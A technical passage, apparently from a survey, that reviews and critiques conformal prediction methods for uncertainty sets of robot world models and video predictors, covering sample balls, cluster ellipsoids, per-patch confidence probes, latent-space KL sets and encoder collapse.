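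Every ball has the same radius for every input, so the total volume is at most $L$ times that of one ball. An input with many possible futures may require a larger set, in which case PCP falls short of conditional coverage for that input even if the generator is perfect. Outliers are also a problem because each one gets as large a ball as a typical sample. The HD-PCP variant keeps only the $\lfloor (1-\alpha)L \rfloor$ samples with the highest density, which makes the set smaller but may discard the samples that matter for a robot. If the model generates a falling cup in one video out of ten, HD-PCP at 90% coverage could remove all of the falls.

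C-PCP, which Dheur and colleagues propose, adjusts the radius to the input. It draws $K$ further samples $\hat y^{(k)}$ and computes the share of them that lie at least as close to the original $L$ samples as the true outcome does:

$$s_{\text{C-PCP}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{l}\|\hat y^{(k)} - \tilde y^{(l)}\| \le \min_{l}\|y - \tilde y^{(l)}\|\Big].$$

Where the model's samples are spread out, a given score corresponds to a larger distance, so the balls grow. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) describes a similar method, CP²-PCP, whose simplest form divides the PCP distance by an estimate of the distance within which 90% of outcomes should fall. This estimate also comes from extra samples. In tests by Dheur and colleagues, the better version of CP²-PCP performed about as well as C-PCP. With $K = L = 100$, their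 usual setting, either method needs 200 generated outcomes per input, or 300,000 generated videos for a calibration set of 1,500.

These adjustments follow the spread of the model's samples, which need not match its error. In CaliBench, one model showed the same die face in all 32 videos. C-PCP would put small balls around that face, although a real die would show a different face in five rolls out of six. Conformal calibration still preserves average coverage, but sometimes by making the set too large to be useful. The C-PCP score cannot exceed 1, so if more than about 10% of the calibration outcomes lie farther out than all $K$ extra samples, the threshold for 90% coverage becomes 1 and the set contains every possible image.

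### Clusters of samples

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, reduce the number of pieces. Their method, CP4Gen, sorts $M$ generated samples into $K$ clusters and computes each cluster's mean $\mu_k$, covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ and share of the samples $w_k$. The score is

$$s(x,y) = -\log \max_{k \le K}\ w_k\, \mathcal{N}(y;\ \mu_k,\ \Sigma_k + \beta^2 I),$$

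where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density and $\beta$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The set is a union of at most $K$ ellipsoids, each stretched in the directions in which its cluster varies. PCP is the special case in which every sample forms its own cluster.

Yang and colleagues used 30 samples per input. On most datasets, CP4Gen needed less than a tenth as many pieces as PCP, and its sets were also smaller. The volume fell more when the outputs were more strongly correlated. It fell by 14% for rainfall in Miami and Key West, which tends to rise and fall together, and by 6% for average rainfall in the two hemispheres. On a dataset of taxi drop-off points, CP4Gen worked best with 30 clusters, so its set had as many pieces as PCP's.

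These tests had at most four output dimensions. Yang and colleagues reduced the rainfall maps from 96 by 192 values to between two and four numbers before building any set. A full covariance matrix for a 3,072-number image has about 4.7 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from 30 samples. For such cases, Yang and colleagues suggest simpler matrices, such as diagonal ones, and expect them to keep most of the benefit, but they did not test this on images. The formula also gives clusters with a small share $w_k$ smaller ellipsoids or none, so a rare accident can drop out of the set, as it can with HD-PCP.

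### Regions of noise

An invertible model turns a noise vector $z$ into an image $\hat Q(z; x)$ and can also recover the noise vector from any image. Dheur and colleagues use this in L-CP, whose score is the length of the recovered vector:

$$s_{\text{L-CP}}(x,y) = \|\hat Q^{-1}(y; x)\| .$$

The set is a ball of noise vectors mapped into images. CONTRA (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2025) uses the same algorithm. The noise space differs from a world model's latent space because the mapping is reversible and loses no information about the image, while an encoder may discard much of it.

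L-CP computes its score with one backward pass and needs no samples. The shape of its set can change with the input, and the set has the right coverage for each input if the model's distribution is correct. But the set is always connected, because a continuous mapping turns a ball into a connected region. If the possible outcomes are a cup on the table and a cup on the floor, a set that includes both also includes a continuous series of images between them.

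The ball also includes all short noise vectors, which almost never occur in high dimensions. With 3,072 independent standard normal values, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to 55, and practically none are shorter than 50. An image whose noise vector is near zero therefore gets an excellent score, although the model would almost never generate it. The need for an inverse also rules out many current video models.

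### What the CIFAR-10 test shows

Dheur and colleagues tried these methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They trained Glow, an invertible model, to generate a picture from a class label. They used 50,000 images for training, 1,500 for calibration and 1,500 for testing, and set the target coverage at 90%. For the box they used M-CP, which combines one interval per pixel value.

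| Method | Shape of the set | Coverage | Median log volume | Worst-slice coverage | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CP | box | 0.900 | −7,100 | 0.855 | 0.5 |
| DR-CP | density above a fixed level | 0.903 | −8,300 | 0.861 | 47 |
| C-HDR | density above a local level | 0.902 | −8,330 | 0.903 | 453 |
| PCP | balls, fixed radius | 0.899 | −7,110 | 0.825 | 203 |
| HD-PCP | balls, densest samples only | 0.899 | −7,120 | 0.819 | 406 |
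| C-PCP | balls, local radius | 0.900 | −7,080 | 0.880 | 408 |
| L-CP | mapped ball of noise | 0.900 | −7,190 | 0.877 | 47 |

The methods have similar coverage, as the theorem implies. For independent data, coverage varies between calibration sets of 1,500 images with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Worst-slice coverage estimates coverage in the part of the input space where it is lowest. It is about 82% for balls of fixed radius and 88% for balls of local radius, while C-HDR reaches the full 90%. C-HDR is also the slowest method, and L-CP comes fairly close to its coverage in about a tenth of the time.

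A simpler remedy in this test is to set a separate threshold for each class. The class label is the only input, and the 1,500 calibration images include about 150 per class, which is enough to do this with any of these scores. The local methods have more to offer for a robot, whose input is a history of images and actions that does not fall into ten predefined groups. The test doesn't show how well they would work there, because generating any image of a cat is a different problem from predicting where a particular cup will be after a push.

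The L-CP result also depends on how the score combines the parts of Glow's noise. The noise comes in three parts with 768, 768 and 1,536 values, and Dheur and colleagues used the largest of the three Euclidean norms as the score. For standard normal noise, the typical norms are 28, 28 and 39, so the largest part would almost always determine the score, and either of the others could have a norm well outside its normal range without affecting it.

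### Volume in thousands of dimensions

Multiplying the radius of a ball by 1.1 multiplies its volume by $1.1^d$ in $d$ dimensions, which is about $10^{127}$ for $d = 3072$. A huge volume ratio can therefore come from a small error in radius or a modest difference in width. If the logarithms in the table are natural, the PCP set has about $10^{530}$ times the volume of the C-HDR set. Widening the C-HDR set by 49% in every direction would produce the same ratio.

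The reported PCP volume also seems too small. A ball with a log volume of −7,110 in 3,072 dimensions has a radius of about 1.3, so any image in it differs from the centre by at most about 0.024 per colour value on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is implausible that 90% of real photographs lie so close to one of a hundred generated ones. Yang and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo estimates of volume, which rely on random sampling, become much less accurate as dimensions increase. The ranking by size therefore deserves less weight than the figures for coverage and time.

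A simple example shows why balls around samples do poorly. Let the true outcome come from a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and let a perfect generator draw from the same distribution. Each coordinate adds 1 on average to the squared distance between an outcome and the mean, so that distance is close to

$$\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4 .$$

The difference between two independent draws has variance 2 in each coordinate, so two draws are about

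$$\sqrt{2 \times 3072} \approx 78.4$$

apart. Both distances vary by only about one unit. A single ball around the mean needs a radius of about 56 to cover 90% of outcomes. PCP with 100 samples needs a radius of about 77, and each of its balls then has more than $10^{400}$ times the volume of the ball around the mean. Drawing more samples barely helps. To have a good chance that one of them lies within 55 of the true outcome, the generator would have to draw more than $10^{160}$.

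Real images are not Gaussian noise, and small balls around samples can fit them better than one ball around the mean. This happens when the outcomes form two tight, well-separated groups, such as images with and without a cup. A ball around the mean then has to span the gap between the groups, and the mean image shows a semi-transparent cup. The Gaussian case is more relevant to the fine detail within each group, such as sensor noise and texture, which no sample reproduces exactly.

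In *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove how close an algorithm can come to the smallest set. Finding that set by estimating the density and keeping the points where it exceeds a threshold generally takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so they compare algorithms with the best single ball instead. Centring a ball on a data point can double the radius, because two points inside a ball of radius $R$ can be up to $2R$ apart. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about $10^{925}$.

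Their own algorithm returns an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The $d$-th root of the ellipsoid's volume is roughly $1 + d^{-1/2}$ times that of the best ball. For a ball, this root is proportional to the radius. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the ellipsoid's root is 1.8% larger for $d = 3072$, which makes its volume $10^{24}$ times as large. They also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm that must return a ball can do nearly as well on every distribution. The hard cases are distributions whose points lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which may well be true of images.

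A conformal version of the algorithm keeps the usual coverage guarantee for exchangeable data. To also guarantee a small volume, it needs on the order of $d^2/\gamma^2$ independent samples, where $\gamma$ is the extra coverage required of the ball used for comparison. For small images and $\gamma = 0.05$, this is about 3.8 billion samples, again ignoring constants. The theorem also covers only a single distribution, with no input $x$. An engineer could apply it to a model's prediction errors, but the resulting set would have the same shape and size for every input.

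### Using a set that no one can list

Even a reasonably small set is awkward to use if all one can do is test whether a given image belongs to it. Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, offers a way to generate members. The method starts from any image $y$ and moves it along the gradient of the score until it reaches the edge of the set:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda\,\big(s(y) - \hat q\big)\, \frac{\nabla s(y)}{\|\nabla s(y)\|^2} .$$

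Along this path, the gap between the score and the threshold shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$ in any dimension, so images both inside and outside the set move toward its boundary. The method needs a score with a usable gradient but no further training.

If the score is the distance from a predicted image $\hat y$, the path is a straight line from the starting image $y_0$ to $\hat y + \hat q\,(y_0 - \hat y)/\|y_0 - \hat y\|$. Starting from random noise therefore gives the prediction with static added, while starting from another plausible future gives a faded or exaggerated version of that future. Both results are in the set, and the conformal guarantee does not distinguish between them, but a planner looking for the worst case is likely to need only the second.

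Harris also turns the sets into a probability distribution by choosing a coverage level at random and then a point on the edge of the set for that level. Many distributions are consistent with the same sets, and how well they forecast depends on how one picks the starting points. The experiments covered rainfall maps, climate models and hurricane tracks, among other problems, but no robot video.

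### Drawing until one sample is acceptable

Another response to the volume problem is to return a list of images instead of a region and aim for sample coverage. To calibrate the length of the list, Shahrokhi and colleagues count the draws $k$ until the first acceptable one for each calibration input. If a single draw succeeds with estimated probability $\hat f(x)$, a first guess at the number needed is

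$$\hat q_\alpha(x) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1 - \hat f(x))} \right\rceil .$$

With $\hat f(x) = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the guess is 11 draws. The estimate may be wrong, so the method uses the shortfall $\max(0,\ k - \hat q_\alpha(x))$ as its nonconformity score and adds the calibrated threshold to every guess. If the threshold is 3, this input gets 14 draws. When the total exceeds the budget, the method abstains.

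This approach would also apply to robot video if "acceptable" meant "within distance $r$ of the image that really followed", because the method needs the checker only during calibration, when the real image is available. The result would resemble PCP, except that it would fix the radius and calibrate the number of samples, rather than the reverse. In the Gaussian example, a radius of 55 would again require more than $10^{160}$ draws. The list is useful only with a looser standard of acceptability, such as the cup ending up in the right place.

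Some checks do not involve the real outcome. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives conformal guarantees that an image generator produces images it has not memorised from its training data. A model can satisfy this criterion while predicting the wrong future.

### C3: confidence for each part of a video

All the sets so far treat an image as one object, so they cannot show, for example, that the background is reliable but the gripper is not. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, which gives a confidence for each small part of a generated robot video. An earlier method from some of the same researchers, in *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025), gives only one value for a whole video.

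C3 works inside the compressed representation in which the video model generates its frames. Each patch of a frame has several numbers, or channels. For each number, a small additional network, the probe, estimates the probability that the generated value $\hat x$ is close to the true one $x^*$:

$$\hat q = P\big(|\hat x - x^*| \le \varepsilon\big).$$

The probe takes the video model's internal features and the robot's actions as input. The most flexible version also takes the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so a user can get a confidence estimate for any level of accuracy. Simpler versions use one fixed tolerance or sort errors into bins. In the standard setup, training the probe does not change the video model.

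Mei and colleagues train the probe with proper scoring rules, which are loss functions that reward honest probabilities. One is the Brier score, $(\hat q - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the generated value was close enough and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat q - y)^2 = p(1-p) + (\hat q - p)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $\hat q = p$. With $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and reporting 0.95 costs about 0.27. The absolute error $|\hat q - y|$ lacks this property. Its expected value for $p = 0.7$ is 0.42 if the probe reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so training on it would produce overconfidence.

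Mei and colleagues display the result as a heat map in pixels, with low confidence in red. To make it, they encode plain red, green and blue frames, blend these encodings according to the confidence of each patch, and run the ordinary decoder on the blend. In one example, the model generated a green object from nowhere in the gripper as it reached for a pot, and the map was red at that spot. Red areas also appeared behind the robot's arm, where the camera could not see. The map shows confidence about compressed values, so it does not give a probability for any individual pixel's colour.

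The main tests used Bridge, a dataset of a small robot arm in 24 environments, and DROID, which has a different arm, more varied scenes and three camera views. To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues sorted predictions into 20 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of predictions that were close enough to the true values. On 83 DROID test trajectories, the average gap was 0.073 and the largest was 0.174. On 110 Bridge trajectories, confidence also matched accuracy closely, with some underconfidence at strict tolerances.

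Confidence was well calibrated, but it correlated only weakly with the actual error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.37 for the fixed-tolerance version and −0.17 for the flexible one. On DROID it was −0.15. Higher confidence therefore went with lower error, as it should, but not closely. For comparison, Mei and colleagues generated several videos per input and used the variance among them to measure uncertainty. This gave a correlation of 0.42 with error, against −0.36 for C3, but required much more computation.

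A further test used 50 trajectories recorded under conditions unlike the training data, including new backgrounds, coloured lighting and a towel or soft toy attached to the gripper. The average calibration gap was 0.10 and the largest was 0.17. This is encouraging, but 50 trajectories in one toy kitchen are a small sample of the ways conditions can change. Changing the model to generate the confidence maps with diffusion forcing, a technique that gives each frame its own noise level, raised the average gap to 0.33.

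Related work uses similar signals for other purposes. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a C3-style probe to a different video model and uses it to decide which tasks need more training data. Areas of low confidence generally coincided with real errors around arms, objects and contacts, although the paper's examples include episodes with poor agreement. Choosing data requires only a useful ranking, so the probabilities can be somewhat inaccurate. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to score each eight-frame chunk of generated video. The training compares chunks generated from recorded actions with the real camera footage. The scores are meant to limit misleading signals when a robot's controller learns from generated video.

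*MEND* (2026) instead aims to detect hallucinations, which it defines as predictions that the actions taken could not have led to. By this definition, a model that always shows the cup staying on the table does not hallucinate, even if the real cup falls half the time. C3 compares each prediction with what actually happened, so it can assign low confidence to such a video.

### Why calibrated confidence is not a coverage guarantee

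Mei and colleagues prove that C3's confidence is calibrated on the training distribution if the probe's training converges to an optimal solution. They cite convergence results for the training algorithm, but for neural networks such results generally show that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen far from an optimal solution. Split conformal prediction requires no assumption about training, only exchangeability.

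If 80% of all values are close enough, a probe that reports 80% everywhere is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show where the errors are. Most patches in a robot video have small errors, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy can be low even if the probe does badly on the few patches where the gripper touches an object. Confidences for individual values also don't give the probability that the whole frame is accurate. If a frame has 4,000 compressed values and each has a true 99% chance of being close enough, 40 will be wrong on average.

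An engineer could use C3's output to build a set that does have a guarantee. For each compressed value $j$, let $w_j(x)$ be the tolerance at which the probe's confidence reaches 90%. The score of a recorded trajectory is the largest ratio of actual error to tolerance:

$$s(x, x^*) = \max_j \frac{|\hat x_j - x^*_j|}{w_j(x)} .$$

Calibrating this score on held-out trajectories gives a box that, with the chosen probability, contains every compressed value of the new video at once. The box is wider where the probe is less confident. Each trajectory counts as one calibration case, however many patches it contains, because patches in the same video depend on one another. The 110 Bridge test trajectories would be just enough for 99% coverage, and the worst one would set the threshold for every later video.

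## Scores and sets in a learned latent space

A conformal set for a feature predictor such as RoboJEPA is usually built for latent coverage, which means covering the encoding of the next observation. The engineer runs the frozen encoder on the image that followed and scores the result against the prediction. The encoder has to stay fixed after that, because retraining it would change every target and score.

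### Plain distance

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used the simplest score on a released DINO-WM model. Their data were 192 transitions from 15 episodes in which a real robot arm picked up, pushed and folded things. The score is the root-mean-squared error between the predicted features $\hat z$ and the encoded features $z$ of the next frame:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (\hat z_j - z_j)^2} .$$

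This score is the Euclidean distance divided by $\sqrt d$, so the conformal set is a ball. When calibration and test cases followed the same distribution, sets with a 90% target covered 90.2% of test cases, and the average threshold was about 1.18. Mittal and Gupta drew both samples, with replacement, from the same 192 transitions. The result therefore confirms that the method works as the theorem predicts on this pool but does not measure coverage on new episodes.

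A threshold of 1.18 is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the features. If each feature had a standard deviation of 1, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. If the standard deviation were 10, an error of 1.18 would be excellent. A ball also allows the same error in every direction, including those where the model is almost always right.

### An ellipsoid fitted to the errors

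In *Pixels to Proofs*, published in June 2026, Nath and colleagues let the shape of the set follow the errors. Their latent states are small. The encoder outputs between 5 and 48 numbers per image, and they append the changes since earlier frames, which gives 10 to 144 numbers in total. Let $e = z_{t+1} - \hat z_{t+1}$ be the prediction error. A second network takes the latent state and action and outputs a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction. Its training loss is

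$$\tfrac12\big(e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e + \ln\det\Sigma\big) .$$

The first term penalises a matrix that is too small for the actual errors, and the second penalises one that is too large. In one dimension, the average loss is lowest when $\Sigma$ equals the mean squared error. The nonconformity score is the first term without the factor of one half, $r = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$. Calibration finds the threshold $q$, and the uncertainty set contains every latent state whose error satisfies $r \le q$.

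Suppose the latent state has two numbers, and for a certain push the network outputs

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The expected errors are about 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, so the score is $r = e_1^2/4 + e_2^2/0.25$. Suppose also that the calibrated threshold is $q = 6.25$. The set is then an ellipse around the prediction that extends $\sqrt{6.25} \times 2 = 5$ units either way along the first axis and $\sqrt{6.25} \times 0.5 = 1.25$ along the second. An error of $(4, 0.5)$ scores $4 + 1 = 5$ and falls inside the ellipse, while an error of $(0.5, 4)$, which has the same length, scores about 64 and falls far outside. If $\Sigma$ had non-zero off-diagonal entries, the ellipse would be tilted.

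If the errors had followed the network's predicted Gaussian distribution, the 90% threshold would have been about 4.6. The threshold of 6.25 makes the ellipse about a sixth longer in each direction than it would be at 4.6. Calibration corrects any scale error that is the same for every input. If every predicted matrix were divided by four, all scores would be four times as large, $q$ would be 25, and the ellipse would stay the same. But if the network underestimates errors only when the gripper touches something, the single threshold averages over contact and free movement, and the sets stay too small during contact.

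Nath and colleagues used these sets in three tasks but trained a covariance network for only one, a simulated two-joint arm called Reacher. For moving a cube and handling a rope, they used a fixed matrix, the sample covariance of the errors. The latent states in those two tasks have 24 numbers, so the matrix has 300 distinct entries, which they could estimate from at least 40,000 recorded errors. A fixed matrix gives every prediction an ellipsoid of the same size and orientation, however hard the situation is to predict.

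The paper describes the calibration transitions as held out, but also as coming from the same expert rollouts used to train the model. If the training data included those transitions, the model's errors on them would tend to be smaller than on new ones, and the ellipsoids would be too small.

### Divergence between encoded and predicted distributions

Recurrent state-space models, such as Dreamer's, encode an image as a distribution over codes and predict a distribution too. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, build a set for this case, under the name LUCID. Their score is the KL divergence between the two:

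$$s = \text{KL}\big[\, q(z_t \mid o_{\le t}) \,\big\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \,\big],$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution after seeing the observations $o$ up to time $t$, and $p$ is the prediction made beforehand. The world model's training already minimises this quantity, which is why Seo and Bajcsy prefer it to a distance chosen from outside.

For one latent coordinate, with an encoded distribution of mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$ and a prediction of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both Gaussian, the score is

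$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{\tau} + \frac{\tau^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 .$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, a gap of 2 between the means gives a score of 2. If the model had predicted a wider distribution, with $\sigma = 2$, the same gap would give a score of 0.82. Like the ellipsoid score, this score penalizes errors less where the model predicts more uncertainty.

The set contains alternative predictions rather than latent vectors. It includes every distribution whose divergence from the model's own is at most the calibrated radius $\epsilon$. A planner can then look for the alternative that would be worst for the robot. The radius limits how much that alternative can raise the probability of an unlikely event. If the model gives an event probability $p$, any distribution in which the event always happens has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$, with equality when the outcomes within the event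 keep their relative probabilities. When the model gives a cup a 10% chance of falling, a radius of about 2.3 is just large enough to include a distribution in which it always falls. When the model gives it a 1% chance, the same radius allows fall probabilities up to about 64%. If the model gives a fall no probability at all, no radius is large enough to include one, and Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their method cannot recover outcomes the world model has not learned to represent.

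The test of the set's shape and size uses a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to avoid a circle. In one version, the steering command is randomly reversed. In the other, the car's position drifts at up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. Both versions are simple enough to compute exactly which states make a collision unavoidable in the worst case. The table compares this exact answer with the one computed in the learned latent space. "False alarms" are safe states labelled unsafe, and "misses" are unsafe states labelled safe.

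| Set | Reversed steering: false alarms / misses | Drift: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball, calibrated radius | 3.7% / 4.6% | 2.3% / 6.6% |
| KL ball, half the radius | 1.1% / 13.6% | 0.1% / 27.1% |
| KL ball, twice the radius | 12.6% / 2.2% | 73.3% / 0.7% |
| Euclidean ball, calibrated radius | 79.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 25.0% |
| KL ball without the in-domain test | 38.1% / 0.1% | 75.9% / 0.0% |

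The Euclidean ball had the same kind of calibration as the KL ball, but one version was far too pessimistic and the other was too optimistic. So two sets can have the same coverage guarantee but contain very different futures. The evidence for the calibrated radius is weaker than it looks, because the radius depends on the miss rate the user picks. Seo and Bajcsy chose 1%, and a different rate would have moved the radius towards one of the alternatives in the table.

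### Feature conformal prediction

Teng, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction*, also measure errors in a latent space, but their sets cover the ordinary output. They split a trained network into a feature part $f$ and a prediction head $g$, so that the prediction for input $X$ is $g(f(X))$. The true output $Y$ has no true feature vector to compare with $f(X)$. They therefore look for a surrogate, any feature vector $v$ that the head would turn into $Y$, and take the distance to the nearest one as the score:

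$$s(X,Y) = \inf_{v:\ g(v) = Y} \|v - f(X)\| .$$

In practice, the method starts from $v = f(X)$, takes a fixed number of gradient steps that bring $g(v)$ closer to $Y$, and measures how far $v$ has moved. The calibrated set is a ball of radius $\hat q$ around $f(X)$ in feature space. Applying the head $g$ to this ball gives the set of outputs $\{g(v) : \|v - f(X)\| \le \hat q\}$. This set usually can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so the method computes intervals that enclose it.

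The benefit arises because the head makes some pixels respond more than others to movement in feature space. With a feature ball of radius 0.2, a pixel whose value changes by 2 per unit of movement, as it might at the edge of an object, gets an interval of 0.4 either side of the prediction. A pixel that changes by only 0.05 per unit, as it might in the middle of a wall, gets 0.01 either side. *Predictive Inference With Fast Feature Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this kind of slope instead of the search. It divides the output error by the norm of the head's gradient, $|Y - g(f(X))| / \|\nabla g\|$, and multiplies the threshold by the gradient norm at each new input.

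On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with a label for every pixel, the average interval length fell from 40.15 to 1.03 at about 91% coverage. Most of that drop reflects a weak baseline, which used the same width for every pixel in every image, so the worst pixel determined the width for all of them. On a synthetic problem with ten outputs, the length fell only from 0.401 to 0.373. When Teng and colleagues repeated the comparison with an untrained network, the advantage disappeared, so it depends on learned features.

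For a world model, $f$ would be the encoder and dynamics predictor together, and $g$ the decoder. The coverage guarantee would then apply to images, which lie outside the latent space. But a decoder with 192 inputs can produce at most a 192-dimensional family of images, and a real camera image, with its sensor noise, will almost never be one of them. When it isn't, no surrogate exists and the exact score is infinite. The gradient search still returns a number, and a set defined by that number keeps its coverage, but the decoded images need not include the real one. The approach suits a head that predicts a few quantities, such as an object's position, better than one that reconstructs the scene. L-CP avoids the problem because every image has its own noise vector.

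### Keeping to latents that resemble the data

A calibrated ball or ellipsoid usually contains the real next encoding, but nearly all its other points may match no possible scene. This matters when an optimiser searches the set, because it will pick whichever point suits its objective. In the car experiment, Seo and Bajcsy's worst-case search used such latents to predict collisions that could not happen, and without a test for them, false alarms under drift rose from 2.3% to 75.9%. Nath and colleagues have another reason for such a test, because their error bound comes from recorded states and may be wrong for a plan that passes through latents unlike any recorded. Both teams therefore calibrate a second set.

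Nath and colleagues use another ellipsoid, this time around the data as a whole:

$$\mathcal I = \{\, z : (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{ID}}^{-1} (z-\mu) \le q_{\text{ID}} \,\} .$$

They set the centre $\mu$ to zero, estimate the covariance $\Sigma_{\text{ID}}$ from half of the calibration states, and choose $q_{\text{ID}}$ so that the region contains 90% of the other half. The planner must keep its entire predicted reachable set inside this region. The region's shape is a reasonable guess because training uses SIGReg, which pushes the encodings towards a Gaussian distribution.

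But much of the region is empty. If the 24 numbers in the rope task's latent state were exactly Gaussian, fewer than one state in a trillion would lie within one standard unit of the centre, yet the centre gets the best possible score. In Reacher, the latent state encodes two successive images of a two-joint arm as ten numbers. Four joint angles determine those images, so the real latent states lie on a surface of at most four dimensions, and almost every point in the ten-dimensional ellipsoid corresponds to no pair of images. The region also restricts states but not actions, so a planner can stay inside it while choosing actions that are rare in the data.

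A density estimator can follow such a surface more closely. Seo and Bajcsy train one by flow matching, which learns a transformation between data and simple noise, and use it to score how unusual a latent state is. They calibrate a cut-off score on held-out real states and require an alternative prediction to put at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{ood}}$ of its probability beyond that cut-off. Their optimiser enforces this limit and the KL limit through penalties, so it can exceed them slightly. Disagreement among an ensemble of predictors can also signal that a latent state is unusual.

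Either way, the guarantee is that a real state from the same distribution passes the test with at least the chosen probability. It doesn't limit how many unreal states also pass, so a test that accepts every vector would satisfy it. Seo and Bajcsy make the same point in their appendix, where they rely on the quality of the learned score to reject implausible states.

### A set of zero size with perfect coverage

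If an encoder collapses and maps every image to the same vector $c$, the calibrated threshold is zero and the conformal set is the single point $c$. This set is ideal by the usual standards of coverage and size, but it is the same whether a cup is on the table or on the floor. The KL score fails in the same way, because the encoder's and predictor's outputs can match exactly when neither depends on its input. The ellipsoid can't be computed because the error covariance is zero and has no inverse, which would at least alert the engineer.

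Something close to this happens in real training. An, Wu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on a navigation task with and without SIGReg (*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, 2026). Without it, the median distance between latents fell from about 18 to 0.006, and the planning success rate fell from at least 96% to 33%. The collapsed model also looked the most robust to camera noise, because noisy and clean images led to almost the same rollout. Ranking these models by the radius of a conformal ball would probably have put the collapsed model first despite its poor planning.

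The radius is also arbitrary in a working model. If we multiply every latent vector by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, all errors and the threshold grow tenfold, and the set contains the same encodings as before, although its volume in 192 dimensions is $10^{192}$ times as large. Stretching a single coordinate is worse because it changes which encodings a ball contains. Suppose one latent number tracks a cup's position and another tracks a lamp's brightness. If we multiply the lamp's number by 100, lamp errors dominate the distance, the threshold rises to cover them, and the ball includes almost any position for the cup.

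The other two scores, the ellipsoid score and KL divergence, do not depend on units. If an invertible matrix transforms the latent space and the engineer refits the error covariance, every ellipsoid score stays the same. KL divergence stays the same under any invertible transformation. But neither score can recover information that the encoder has thrown away.

A more useful measure of size compares the radius with the distances between situations the user needs to tell apart. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, An and colleagues added noise to the images and measured how far the encodings of one history spread, relative to the distance to the nearest other history. The median ratio was 1.41 for an ordinary LeWorldModel and 1.86 after eight predicted steps. A ball wide enough to cover the noise would therefore usually reach the encoding of another situation. After training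 with noisy images, the ratios fell to 0.10 and 0.19. To check that the small spread did not come from collapse, An and colleagues also counted how often rollouts from different states stayed apart. This share was at least 97% with SIGReg and 7% without it, but computing it requires labels for the true state.

### One encoded observation is not the true distribution

Seo and Bajcsy prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, their KL ball contains the distribution that the encoder outputs after seeing the next image. They introduce the ball as a set meant to contain the system's true latent dynamics, but the theorem is narrower than that. The encoder's distribution expresses its uncertainty about one outcome that has already occurred, whereas the true dynamics are a distribution over all the outcomes that could have followed.

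The difference can be large. Suppose a certain push knocks the cup over 5% of the time, and the world model gives a fall a probability of one in a billion. Take an encoder that always identifies the result with certainty. In 95% of calibration cases the cup stays, and the divergence is practically zero. In the rest it is $\ln 10^9 \approx 20.7$. With plenty of data and a 90% target, the calibrated radius is practically zero too, and the ball covers the encoded outcome 95% of the time. The divergence between the true distribution and the model's is

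$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{1 - 10^{-9}} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.84 ,$$

so the true distribution is never in the ball. A planner searching the ball for the worst case would find no alternative in which the cup has a real chance of falling.

There is no gap if the radius is large enough to cover every possible outcome. KL divergence is convex, so if each outcome's encoded distribution lies within the radius, so does their average, which is the true distribution over codes for that push. The error therefore comes from the outcomes that the set misses. Lowering the miss rate to 1% would fix the example above, but not if a fall occurred in only one push out of a thousand.

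Nath and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming a deterministic world, in which the true state and the action determine the next state, so there is only one outcome to cover. The assumption does not fully hold in the latent space, because two physical states with the same recent images can still develop differently.

Covering a distribution directly requires either distributions to calibrate on or further assumptions. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) uses further assumptions to cover the unknown parameters of a distribution. It builds a conformal set for the observable response, then uses a forward model, which describes how parameters produce responses, to find the parameters compatible with that set. A roboticist would need a trustworthy forward model to do this, but would have to rely on the world model, whose trustworthiness is in question.

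### What training does about collapse

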